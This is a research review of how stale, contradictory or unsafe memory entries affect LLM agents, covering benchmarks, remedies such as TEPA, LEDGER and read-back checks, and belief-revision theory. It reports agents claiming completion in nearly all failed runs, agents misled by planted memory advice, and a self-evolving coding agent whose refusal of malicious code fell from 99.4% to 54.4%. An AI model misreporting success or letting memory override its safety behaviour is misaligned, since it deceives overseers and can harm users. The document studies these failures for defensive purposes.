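| Complete; a number changes its meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Complete; a field or value changes, shown only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete; a field or value changes, shown in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |

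Incomplete documentation gives the range of a number but not its meaning, as in "priority is an integer from 1 to 4". Agents with experience had learned the meaning from the earlier request, while those without had to guess or work it out from the result. Valid experience helped most in this setting, adding 37 points. After the change, agents with outdated experience fell 40 points below those without any, a pollution index of 0.63.

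In the last row of the table, the tool definition in the prompt listed the correct name, "guests", but many agents still wrote "attendees". One model noticed that a field it had used was missing from the new definition, and reasoned, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

Experience made the agents less likely to check the documentation. When only the documentation showed the correct fields, every agent without experience searched it before writing anything, but at most 6% of the experienced agents did. The experienced agents referred to their earlier task equally often whether it was valid or outdated. With complete documentation, the agent reported that the task was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs with outdated experience. An agent that writes such a report back to its memory adds a false record of success.

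The pooled success rate was 23%, but the six models differed widely. Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in 93% of these runs, GLM-5.3-Flash in 40%, and Muse-Glimmer-30B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 and Inkling each in 2% or less. Qwen also began by repeating the old usage, but it looked up the stored result after every write and corrected its mistakes. None of the six is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may fail at different rates.

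### Which remedies worked

Xu and colleagues then added various things to the final task for agents with outdated experience. Dashes mark combinations that they did not test.

| Added to the final task | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls per task, complete documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% | 4.0 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | – | 3.9 |
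| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation before writing | 29% | – | 4.0 |
| The same instruction in the task message | 99% | 25% | 3.7 |
| The service returns the stored object after each write | 79% | – | 4.6 |
| Instruction to read back the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% | 6.5 |

Telling the agents about the update barely helped. An instruction to read the documentation did harm when placed in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes the conversation. The agents followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the final ones. By then the conversation contained the old version's documentation, which may have made a second search seem unnecessary. When the same sentence was in the task message, every agent searched. Searching solved the problem if the documentation contained the answer, and otherwise made almost no difference.

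Reading back the result worked in both settings. Even without an instruction to check, agents that wrote the old usage and then looked at what the service had stored succeeded in 94 of 97 runs, compared with one of the 184 runs in which they did not look. With incomplete documentation, however, reading back took 10.6 model calls per task, compared with 3.1 for an agent whose experience was valid. The check also comes after the action, so it can't undo a sent email or a deleted file. The agent must also act on what it sees. When the service returned the stored object automatically, 59 of the 77 remaining failures came from agents that received an object with the wrong contents and did not try again.

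An agent that can't check every memory entry has to choose which ones to check. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* gave agents inherited memories and let them verify only a few against the current record. Most of the sixteen models did not check the remembered constraint on the action they were inclined to take, and they followed it even when it was out of date. In this test, the problem went away when the models were instructed to check such constraints first, but that instruction would be less useful if the stale entry were of another kind.

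Memory studies often give the agent a history written by the researchers, which can hide how much outdated experience hurts performance. Xu and colleagues compared such histories with the agents' own experience on the same tasks. After the change, 88% of runs succeeded with a written history in which the agent makes the call, reads back the result and confirms it, compared with 46% with the agents' own experience. Agents given this written history copied the check along with the call, and 84% of them read back their result, compared with 30% of agents with their own experience. When the researchers removed the check from the written history, success dropped to 58%. A study that used the written history with the check would have measured about a fifth of the real loss. Storing a check as part of each procedure may therefore help, although Xu and colleagues did not test this.

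### Stored notes and real software

In the experiments above, the experience was still in the conversation. Xu and colleagues also tested moving it to a store, using final tasks that depend on the earlier task. For example, the user names two people as "my review panel" and later asks for a meeting with the panel.

| Where the experience is | Valid | Outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% |
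| Memory file in the prompt | 99% | 72% |
| Notes retrieved by similarity | 96% | 76% |
| Skill, with a note | 91% | 61% |

Outdated experience lowers success by 20 to 30 points in the three forms of stored memory, yet the agents still do far better than without memory, where they succeed on 3% to 10% of these tasks. The harm condition predicts this because the benefit *b* is very large. The agent can learn who is on the panel only from memory, so the outdated field names do not cancel out the benefit. Agents with stored notes also searched the documentation more often than those with the experience in their conversation, which may be why they lost less. Success after a change fell as the conversation included more earlier tasks, from 46% with one task to 33% with three and 26% with ten.

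The same kind of loss appears when real software changes. In *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026), agents built up memories on version 15 of GitLab, a website for managing software projects, and then reused them on version 18. ReasoningBank solved 70 of 180 tasks with its old memory and 90 when it started afresh on the new version. Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines from past runs, solved 62 and 88. Judging by the logs, the old entries appear to have contained details of the previous page layout, such as button identifiers. An agent that starts afresh still builds a new memory as it works, so the comparison shows that old memory is worse than new memory, not that it is worse than none.

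El Hattami and colleagues' own system, SKILL.nb, solved 111 tasks with its old memory and 110 when it started afresh. It stores each step of a procedure in up to three forms: code, a description in words, and the aim of the step. Before and after a step, the program checks that the page is in the expected state. If the code fails the check, the agent falls back on the description and then on the aim, which is less likely to depend on the layout.

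Memory had mixed effects in other tests. In *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026), five models worked in a simulated shop whose tools changed between versions. With records or summaries from earlier versions, most models made fewer tool calls, but their success rates did not rise and often fell. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with either, while Claude Opus 4.5 did better with full records and worse with summaries. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a memory module raised GPT-5.4's score on changed tools from 6.24 to 6.71 out of 10, still below the 7.23 it had scored on the original tools.

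An agent can also do worse with memory than without it when nothing has changed. *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (2026) gave a simulated driver memories from ten pools of past episodes. Without memory, the driver avoided a collision in 51% of runs. Two memory designs each beat that figure with only one of the ten pools, and each lowered it by 20 percentage points on average. A memory store that does worse than no memory therefore needs an audit, but stale entries may not be the cause. Results from a single pool can also mislead, since one of the designs reached 67% with the first pool.

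### Navigating with an outdated map

*When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) measures the harm from stale memory in an agent crossing an 8-by-8 grid of ice and holes, where a wrong entry can be fatal. The agent's memory holds one entry for each of the 64 squares, such as "SAFE at (2,5)". Some squares then change from ice to hole or from hole to ice, but the entries stay the same. At every step the prompt also shows the true current grid, so the agent has the correct information even when a stale entry contradicts it.

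The table gives the results when changes came in clusters before the start and made about 9 of the 64 entries stale. Each cell shows the share of 250 runs that reached the goal, followed by the share that ended in a hole. The rest ran out of steps.

| Model | All entries | Filtered entries | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.4% / 74.4% | 32.8% / 31.6% | 28.8% / 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.4% / 49.6% | 49.6% / 31.2% | 53.6% / 30.0% |
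| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.0% / 12.0% | 82.0% / 10.0% | 80.0% / 8.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 74.8% / 21.6% | 83.2% / 10.0% | 83.2% / 1.6% |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was affected most and succeeded half as often with the outdated map as with no map. The newer models' success rates fell less, and Qwen's did not fall. Sun and Zhang also tested scattered changes and changes during the run. Across the twelve combinations of model and type of change, the unfiltered memory lowered the success rate in ten, made no difference in one, and raised it in one (GLM-5.1 with changes during the run, from 93.2% to 96.8%).

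With GPT-4o, the fatal runs on unfiltered memory lasted 8.5 steps on average, while successful runs lasted 14.5. In one example the agent followed the remembered route straight to square (5,4), which had turned into a hole, and died at step 9. With that entry removed, it took a detour and reached the goal.

The harm condition explains why memory did so badly here. The agent can see the whole grid, so it learns nothing new from correct entries. The benefit *b* is close to zero, so trusting a stale entry even occasionally is enough to do harm. A robot that sees only the room it is in would gain more from its map, and might do better with a partly outdated map than with none.

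Sun and Zhang's filter, OMCD, checks the memory before the agent moves. It gives the model the current grid and ten entries at a time, and prompts it for a yes-or-no judgment and a brief reason for each entry. The program then leaves out the entries judged stale, and repeats the check if the grid changes during a run. Batches of ten need 7 model calls instead of 64, and on scattered changes they lowered GPT-4o's detection score (F1) only from 94.1% to 91.4%. A simpler method, which prompts the model to clean up the whole memory at once, helped GPT-4o much less and left it with a 66.0% death rate.

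The filter removed most of the harm, but only GPT-4o did clearly better with filtered memory than with none. When Sun and Zhang gave GPT-4o the correct list of stale entries, its success rate hardly changed, which suggests that the remaining failures came mainly from poor choices of route rather than from missed stale entries.

All of these runs gave the current grid as text. When it was given as a picture, Qwen still detected stale entries well, with an average F1 of 88.7%, but GLM-5.1's F1 fell to 6.7%. GLM marked a "safe" entry as stale about equally often whether the square was ice (5.0%) or a hole (4.5%). Its stated confidence was 100% every time, and in the examples Sun and Zhang reproduce, its output described the picture as agreeing with the memory. Such a check can't serve as an audit, because the memory entry has influenced how the model describes the picture. In a small trial with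 pictures, the filter did not consistently help.

### Revoking entries that stop working

OMCD needs a view of the current state of the world, but an agent often has only the outcomes of its own actions. TEPA uses these outcomes to decide when to revoke an entry. After each task, the program does the following:

1. It reduces the new evidence to a key and a value. The key is what the evidence is about, such as reading a certain type of file, and the value is the tool that worked.
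2. It looks up the active entries with the same key. If an entry has the same value, the program adds one to its support count *s*. If the value differs, it adds one to the conflict count *f*.
3. It estimates the probability that a contradicted entry is still valid as *q* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2). It revokes the entry if *q* is below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the entry's recent success rate is below 0.34 with at least three outcomes to judge by.
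4. A new value with three supporting observations becomes a candidate. It becomes active, and so available for retrieval, once its own *q* reaches 0.6.

The second test in step 3 lets the program react quickly. An entry with 20 past successes would need 49 conflicts before *q* fell below 0.3. If the program checks the last three outcomes, two failures are enough to revoke the entry, because one success in three is 0.333. This rule will sometimes revoke a good entry, since one that works 80% of the time fails at least two of three attempts about one time in ten. The program can undo this mistake by reactivating the entry from the archive when new evidence supports it.

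The main test has 160 tasks in four phases. In the reversal phase, the tool that used to work stops working and another replaces it without announcement. A second version of the test uses real data files and software libraries. The table shows success during the reversal phase.

| Method | Simulated tools | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| Append everything | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| Keep the latest value for each key | 21.0% | 20.3% |
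| No memory | 30.9% | 29.8% |
| Clear the memory after a failure | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| TEPA | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Appending everything gives a pollution index of 0.32. TEPA's few errors mostly occurred in the first attempts after the reversal, before enough conflicts had built up. Without the revocation step, TEPA scored 21.1%.

Keeping the latest value worked well on plain fact updates, where a message states the new value. It fails here because the program stores a value only after a success. The agent keeps using the old tool and failing, so the program never overwrites the old entry. Revocation breaks this loop because it also counts failures.

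TEPA did not beat the baseline in every test. In a test with changing user preferences, the session itself contained fresh feedback, and an agent without memory did well. A stricter version of TEPA, which tries out each candidate on three tasks before activating it, only matched that agent. An agent that appended everything to its memory scored 13.8% when the preferences reversed, against 83.7% for the agent without memory.

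The tests of changing tools and preferences are also simpler than real use. A fixed program, rather than a language model, acts on the retrieved entries, so the tests do not measure how often a model would follow a stale one. They also supply clean keys, so TEPA does not have to recognise when two differently worded entries concern the same thing. Corrupting 20% of the keys lowered success during the reversal from 95.0% to 77.7%, still well above the rate without memory.

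In a separate test, a language model answered questions from stored facts. When the answer required combining several facts, TEPA got 4.0% right, while appending everything got 8.0%. On single facts from a very long history, TEPA got 0% and appending everything got 35.0%. TEPA without revocation also scored 0% on the long history, so revocation was probably not the cause of the failure there.

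## Entries and rules that contradict each other

A stale entry is often discovered when a newer entry contradicts it. But two current entries can also contradict each other, as the engineers' instructions do in the deployment agent's store. One engineer wanted the database tables changed before customers switch to the new version, and the other wanted customers switched first.

Every entry covers a set of situations, such as all deployments or all days since 10 June. Let *C*<sub>a</sub> and *C*<sub>b</sub> be the situations that entries *a* and *b* cover as written, and let *v*<sub>a</sub> and *v*<sub>b</sub> be the facts or instructions they give. The entries contradict each other if

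*C*<sub>a</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>b</sub> ≠ ∅, and *v*<sub>a</sub> is incompatible with *v*<sub>b</sub>

Neither engineer stated a condition, so each instruction covers every deployment. At least one situation therefore falls under both entries, and the agent can't accept both in that situation. "The database ran version 14 until 10 June" and "The database has run version 16 since 10 June" don't contradict each other, because the periods don't overlap.

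Contradictions have four causes, and each calls for a different repair.

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The world changed | "The database runs version 14" (March) and "runs version 16" (June) | Make the newer value current and end the older one |
| One entry was always wrong | "Backups start at 02:00" and "Backups start at 20:00", a misreading of the same schedule | Check the schedule and remove the wrong entry, whichever is older |
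| Each holds under its own conditions | The two engineers' instructions | Add the missing condition to each |
| Sources disagree | A written policy requires approval for every deployment, and an engineer says small fixes are exempt | Keep both and ask someone with authority over the policy |

When sources disagree, one may be wrong, but nothing in the store shows which. The wording of the entries seldom shows why they disagree. For example, a conflict between "runs version 14" and "runs version 16" could come from an upgrade or a typing error.

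### Revising a belief and updating it

Logicians studied how to change a set of beliefs long before LLM agents existed. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, examined how to add or remove a sentence without leaving the set inconsistent. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, argued that revision and update need different rules. Revision adds new information about a world that has stayed the same, while update records a change in the world, such as a 5% increase in an employee's salary.

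The same sentence can lead to different conclusions in the two cases. Suppose the shop has a main database and a standby copy. The agent believes that both run the same version, either 14 or 16, but doesn't know which. It then learns that the standby runs version 16.

- If it learns this by querying the standby, nothing has changed in the world. The agent should revise its beliefs and conclude that the main database runs version 16 too.
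- If an engineer reports having just upgraded the standby, the world has changed. The agent should update its beliefs, and the main database may still run version 14.

This adapts an example about lights in two rooms from Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*. The formal definitions, which Aravanis (2021), in *Relevance in Belief Update*, sets side by side, give the same results. Let [*K*] be the situations that the agent's beliefs *K* allow, and [φ] the situations in which the new sentence φ is true. Revision (∗) and update (⋄) then give

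[*K* ∗ φ] = min([φ], ≤<sub>*K*</sub>)

[*K* ⋄ φ] = ⋃<sub>*w* ∈ [*K*]</sub> min([φ], ≤<sub>*w*</sub>)

Revision picks the situations in [φ] that are most plausible given the beliefs as a whole. Update takes each situation that the agent thought possible and finds the nearest one in which φ is true. The agent began with two possible situations, (14, 14) and (16, 16), where the first number in each pair is for the main database. Revision keeps only (16, 16), because it already fits the new sentence. Update also keeps (16, 16), but it changes (14, 14) to (14, 16), so the agent now considers (16, 16) and (14, 16) possible.

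Bonanno shows that revision and update are formally close, with revision obeying stricter versions of some of the rules for update. Which one applies depends on how the agent got the information. A store that records only "standby: 16" has lost the detail the agent needs to draw the right conclusion about the main database.

Update and revision also differ when the beliefs are already contradictory. In Katsuno and Mendelzon's formulation, updating an inconsistent set leaves it inconsistent, while revising it with a consistent sentence makes it consistent. A program that treats every new entry as a report that the world has changed is therefore using an operation that doesn't repair existing contradictions.

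Neither theory covers all four causes. Both assume that new information is reliable, so they require the agent to add it to its beliefs. They give no guidance for an agent that has just read an outdated manual.

Truth maintenance systems were an early engineering solution to contradictory beliefs. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes them as a new way to represent knowledge about beliefs. Such a system stores each belief with the reasons for it. A reason can include the absence of another belief, as in "use the standard port unless an entry names a different one", so new information can remove an old conclusion. When two beliefs contradict each other, the system traces their reasons back to the underlying assumptions and withdraws one of these, along with every conclusion that has no other support.

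In the deployment agent's store, the tip to skip the confirmation question depends on the record that version 2.8 deployed successfully. If the program has saved that dependency and a status page shows that the servers crashed, a truth maintenance system could withdraw the record and the tip together. It would still need outside evidence to choose between the record and the status page.

### Where "newest wins" fails

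Many stores settle contradictions by keeping the newest entry. This is correct when the world has changed and the program knows which value took effect last. Even after a change, the last entry to arrive may be out of date. In StaleBench, overwriting reduced accuracy when outdated reports arrived late.

When one entry was wrong from the start, age doesn't show which entry to keep. If the agent reads the backup schedule correctly in March and misreads it in June, a rule of keeping the newest entry replaces a true value with a false one. When sources disagree, the same rule favours the most recent one, so an engineer's later remark about small fixes would override a written policy, whether or not the engineer has the authority to make exceptions.

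The rule also causes harm when both entries are right under their own conditions. If the second engineer's instruction replaces the first, the agent will in every deployment switch customers to the new version before changing the tables. The next release that needs a new column will fail because the column does not exist yet.

*Mental Model Management* (Kramer, 2026) proposes separating the detection of a conflict from its repair. The program first marks the two statements as conflicting and deletes neither, since they may refer to different circumstances. A model then looks for a version that states when each one holds. For the engineers' instructions, this could be "Add new columns before the switch, and remove old ones after it." Kramer illustrates these steps with examples but does not test them. A model could also invent a condition that reconciles two entries when one is false, so the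 new version needs evidence too.

### Conflicts without a single answer

Sometimes the memory store doesn't contain enough information to settle a conflict. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TANGLE, a benchmark of 541 such cases of three types. Each case gives a model 8 to 11 relevant memories about a fictional user, six distracting ones on related topics, and an ordinary request that omits the detail that would settle the conflict.

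- In 193 cases, a preference depends on context. One user prefers to hear about work in person in some settings and by detailed text in others, and the request doesn't mention the setting.
- In 121 cases, the user's behaviour keeps swinging back and forth. Someone adopts a strict sleep schedule, abandons it and tries again, so the latest memory doesn't show what will last.
- In 227 cases, sources disagree. For an insurance claim, a written policy and a spoken exception give different instructions, and nobody has confirmed the exception.

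A good answer might ask for the missing detail, give advice for each possibility, or suggest a step the user can reverse. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 graded each answer from 0 to 4 on five abilities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for the missing information, and staying faithful to the memories.

None of the five models tested (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) averaged as much as 15 points out of 20. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, the average was 14.79 for preferences that depend on context, 11.92 for sources that disagree and 10.81 for changing behaviour. Every model was weakest at asking for the missing information. In the cases of changing behaviour, the models scored about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness but less than 0.7 for asking, because they recounted the user's history correctly but then recommended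 a fixed plan.

Simple rules did not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues tried keeping the latest behaviour, the most frequent preference, or the value from the highest-ranked source. Each rule picked one value in every case it applied to, so it never led the agent to ask a question or state a condition. Choosing the most frequent preference was also unstable, because preferences tied in 28.0% of the cases and the lead was at most one memory in 71.5%.

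A two-step prompt did better. The model first identifies what is uncertain and picks one of six actions: commit to an answer, give conditional advice, ask, verify, defer, or suggest a reversible trial. It then writes a reply that carries out that action. The prompt improved the match between confidence and evidence for all three models tested with it, although Gemini's overall score barely changed because its answers covered less of the relevant detail.

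Every case in TANGLE is unresolvable by design, so its scores don't show how often a model would ask a needless question when the conflict can be resolved from the store. An assistant that asks about everything would be tiresome, and its users might stop reading the questions.

The answering model also needs to receive both sides of a conflict. In a second test, four memory systems extracted memories from long conversations. Letta kept both sides in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. If a system keeps only one side, the model may give a confident answer that accurately reflects the memories it received.

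### When the agent follows the wrong entry

If retrieval returns only the wrong one of two contradictory entries, the agent has to notice the problem from the task itself. *The Compliance Trap* (Chen et al.) tested how well agents do this by giving five models misleading advice for tasks on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites. The advice was plausible and named real buttons and links, but following it led to the wrong result. Each model also attempted the same tasks without memory.

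Chen and colleagues divide the effect of a memory entry into three stages: entry, when its advice first changes an action; propagation, when the advice continues to influence later actions; and recovery, when the agent returns to a correct course. To study these stages, they showed the advice only at the first step, at every step, or only from the third step on.

The table covers 77 tasks, minus a few that some models could not be scored on, with the advice visible at every step. Another model judged whether the agent's first action followed the advice. The loss is the average difference in success between the two runs of each task in which it did:

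loss = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*y*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>none</sup> − *y*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>wrong</sup>)

Here *n* is the number of tasks in which the agent followed the advice, and each *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

| Model | Followed at first step | Success on those tasks, no memory | Success on those tasks, wrong advice | Loss in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% | 2.1 (−10.6 to 14.9) |
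| Gemma-4-26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% | 7.1 (−4.8 to 19.1) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% | 9.4 (−3.8 to 22.6) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% | 18.5 (3.7 to 33.3) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% | 25.5 (11.8 to 39.2) |

All five models followed the wrong advice about equally often, but success rates fell the most for the two models that succeed most often without memory. For the other three, the drop could be due to chance. The selection of the 77 tasks also exaggerates the effect, because Chen and colleagues chose tasks whose outcome had changed when one of the Qwen models received helpful or misleading advice.

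The test was therefore repeated on MemTrapBench, a set of 231 browser tasks built for the study, each with a known correct path and a built-in trap. Wrong advice lowered Qwen3.5-9B's success rate by 9.5 points, from 10.8% to 1.3%, and Gemini-3-Flash's by 26.0 points, from 32.9% to 6.9%. In relative terms, each of the four models tested lost between 79% and 94% of its successes. So on these tasks the stronger models lost more points mainly because they started with higher success rates, not because the advice misled them more easily.

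The agents rarely recovered from wrong advice. On WebArena, the two Qwen models returned to the path they had taken without memory in 7% to 15% of the runs that wrong advice had diverted, compared with 27% to 42% of the runs that helpful advice had diverted. Seeing the advice at every step hurt Qwen3.5-27B more than seeing it once. Moving the advice from the system prompt to the bottom of each page description made almost no difference.

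Chen and colleagues wrote the misleading entries for the test, partly with the help of Claude Opus 4.7, so the results do not measure how often an agent's own memory would mislead it. In a preliminary test on 684 WebArena tasks, memories generated by the system itself changed the success rate by only −1.9 points for the smaller Qwen model and +1.7 for the larger. All five models are also weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

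A warning to verify the advice before acting reduced the harm to Qwen3.5-27B on MemTrapBench by 17.2 points, but also reduced the benefit of helpful advice by 11.0 points. Another approach is to run the task without memory and retry with memory only after a failure. With helpful entries, this raised the same model's success on the 77 WebArena tasks to 50.6%, compared with 41.6% when it always saw the entries and 40.3% without memory. The method requires a verifier that recognises failure and tasks where a failed first attempt does no lasting damage, which rules out many deployments.

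### Choosing by person

A program can also settle a conflict before the model sees it. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes a system that turns people's corrections into rules for an agent. If the same person later changes a correction, the new rule replaces the old one. If different people disagree, the program keeps all their rules and chooses among them when someone makes a request.

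1. If the person making the request wrote one of the conflicting rules, the program uses that person's rule.
2. Otherwise it uses the rule with the most supporting corrections.
3. If no rule has a majority, it uses none of them.

Suppose one financial analyst tells the agent to report revenue as QRR and another prefers a different measure, ARR. The agent gives each analyst the measure they prefer, and gives a third colleague whichever has more support. This works well for preferences, because the two rules no longer contradict each other once each specifies who is asking.

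This method works less well for facts and procedures. The right time to change the database tables depends on the change, not on which engineer requests the deployment. A majority can also be wrong about a fact, and counting corrections may give extra weight to someone who corrects the agent often. The third step leaves the contradiction unresolved, because the agent then acts without a rule unless it asks for one.

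Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested the system on 71 scenarios. The agent received corrections while working on one company and then had to apply them to another. With the system, it complied with 95% of what the corrections required, compared with 55% when it retrieved pieces of past conversations and 10% without memory. The same team built the system, the scenarios and the grading rules.

The overall gain is weak evidence about the effect of the conflict rule, because the full system differs from simple retrieval in many other ways. An earlier version without the rule, which gave extra weight to entries from the matching person, also scored 100% on the three scenarios labelled as involving several users or a conflict between them.

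### Choosing by source

*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) assigns trust levels to types of source rather than to people. A language model reads each message or document and extracts claims, such as "the payments service uses PostgreSQL 14". Fixed rules then decide which value is current. User messages, tool results and code changes have level 3, documents level 2, and the agent's own messages and tool calls level 1.

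If a claim repeats the current value, the program adds the new source to the entry's provenance. A different value replaces the current one only if its source has at least the current value's trust level. Otherwise the program stores the claim as disputed and never retrieves it. If there is no current value, the program accepts one from a source at level 2 or 3, but holds a claim from a level 1 source until it is confirmed.

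Islam and colleagues trace the rules through one fact, the database of a payments service.

| Day | Source and trust level | Claim or request | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User (3) | PostgreSQL 14 | Creates an entry, valid from day 1 |
| 3 | README file (2) | PostgreSQL 12 | Stores the claim as disputed |
| 5 | User (3) | PostgreSQL 14 | Adds the message to the entry's provenance |
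| 9 | Migration log (3) | PostgreSQL 16 | Ends the old entry on day 9 and creates a new one |
| 12 | User | "Forget the database" | Erases the values and their sources, and records the deletion |

On day 4, the program returns version 14, whereas "newest wins" would have chosen version 12 from the README. On day 10, it returns version 16, but still returns version 14 for a question about day 6. On day 13, it returns no answer and gives the user's deletion request as the reason.

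The main test used artificial histories of coding projects in which facts change, sources conflict and users ask the agent to forget things. Islam and colleagues developed the rules on one set of histories and ran the finished system once on a second set. One version of the system, LEDGER+EP, also searches the original conversation when the stored facts do not cover a question. Full replay gives the model the entire history every time.

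| Method | Correct, development histories | Correct, new histories |
|---|---|---|
| LEDGER+EP | 94.3% | 91.1% |
| LEDGER | 90.9% | 88.2% |
| Full replay | 82.1% | 83.3% |
| Search of past messages | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Mem0 | 66.8% | 66.2% |
| No memory | 29.5% | 29.4% |

The difference was largest on questions about a fact that a document or the agent itself had contradicted. LEDGER answered 62 of 67 correctly, while full replay answered 31. With the full history in its context, the model often gave the answer from an outdated document or the agent's earlier guess instead of the user's.

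This shows that the program applies its ranking more reliably than the answering model, GPT-4.1 mini, picks the right source unaided. It does not show that the ranking is right, because Islam and colleagues wrote the test histories themselves, and the contradictions in them come only from documents and the agent, the sources that the ranking trusts less. On 210 questions from LongMemEval, an outside benchmark of long chats, full replay and a version of LEDGER+EP that always adds past messages both scored 74.8%, but the LEDGER+EP version used about 1% as much text.

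The guarantees rest on four assumptions:

- The model extracts each claim correctly and files it under the same name every time.
- It matches each question or deletion request to the right facts.
- The trust ranking reflects how reliable the sources are.
- A value becomes valid when someone states it, so "we migrated last Tuesday" counts as a change today.

LEDGER made 47 errors on the 512 development questions. Of these, 20 occurred because it did not connect a question with a stored fact, and 16 because it had missed the first statement of a value. None of the 47 came from applying a rule incorrectly.

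The third assumption can fail even when every step works as designed. Suppose the migration log never reaches the store, but on day 10 someone correctly changes the README to version 16. The README has trust level 2 and the user's statement from day 1 has level 3, so the program stores the correct value as disputed and keeps giving version 14 as the answer. This continues until a user, a tool result or a code change reports the upgrade. Since the program keeps disputed claims, an auditor could look for those newer than the current value and check them by querying the database.

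When sources are equally trusted, LEDGER still keeps the newest claim. If two engineers give different instructions, the second replaces the first, even if each is right under its own conditions. Islam and colleagues limit the system to facts with one current value, which excludes instructions like these.

The deletion record, called a tombstone, shows that the program deleted a fact but does not contain its value. It lets the agent say that it deleted the information instead of claiming that it never had it. When a request only described the fact to forget, LEDGER sent no deleted values to the model afterwards, while full replay sent them for 46 questions and Mem0 for 18. However, the delete functions of full replay and Mem0 needed the identifier of the original message in this test.

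Unlike revocation, this deletion leaves nothing in the store for an auditor to inspect. If the agent damages the payments database on day 10 and the user asks it to forget the database on day 12, the store no longer shows which version of the database it listed on day 10. Older backups and run logs may still show it, because LEDGER does not delete from them, but then they also keep the value the user wanted erased.

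## Entries that lead to unsafe actions

An entry can be current, agree with every other entry, and still lead the agent to do harm. Let *c* be a situation, meaning the request, the state of the world and whatever else the model has in its context. An entry *e* is unsafe in *c* if retrieving it makes a harmful action *H* more likely:

*P*(*H* | *c*, *e* retrieved) > *P*(*H* | *c*, *e* not retrieved)

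The right-hand side is needed because an agent may do harm that its memory did not cause. If it would leak a password with or without the entry, removing the entry does not prevent the leak. The people who run the agent have to decide what counts as harmful, because the definition leaves that open.

Suppose the deployment agent's store contains "On 3 April the agent skipped the confirmation question, and version 2.7 deployed without trouble." The record is true, and it can't go stale because it is dated. But if the new servers fail to start before a later deployment, the record makes the agent more likely to skip the question that would have revealed the failure. The agent still needs the record to answer an engineer who asks which deployments skipped the question.

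Entries containing private data can cause similar problems. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant in a medical practice that stores notes on one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart problems. The notes help staff care for her. When a second diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant retrieves these notes and includes the first patient's details in its reply.

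A permission can become unsafe when it expires. The entry "Dana may delete old backups without approval until 30 June" is harmless in June. In July, a model that checks the date will refuse, but one that overlooks it will delete the backups, so whether the entry is unsafe also depends on the model that reads it. If someone shortens the entry to "Dana may delete old backups without approval", it becomes stale in July, and even a model that checks dates cannot tell from the entry that the permission has expired.

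Whether an entry is safe depends on the situation in which the agent uses it, so an auditor can't label entries safe or unsafe from their wording. The auditor has to judge whether the agent is likely to meet a situation in which the entry does harm.

### Lessons drawn from success

Agents can produce such entries without an attacker. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested memory as one route to "misevolution", their term for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. They had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of ordinary software repairs three times and distil strategies from its attempts. When asked to write malicious code, the agent refused 99.4% of requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Because the comparison was with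 an empty memory, some of the effect may come from having any programming advice in the prompt.

In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history listed past actions and their feedback, then ended with a new request for which the usually rewarded action was wrong. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the unsafe action in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, no model ever did so. The rates show how readily a model follows a misleading record of success, but the researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an agent would collect such a record.

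A longer simulation suggests how that could happen. An agent based on Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds and answered ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The record of that refund was accurate, but from then on the agent associated refunds with high ratings.

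As a remedy, Shao and colleagues prompted the agent to treat its memories as reference only and to decide independently. Refusals of malicious coding requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the written histories, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

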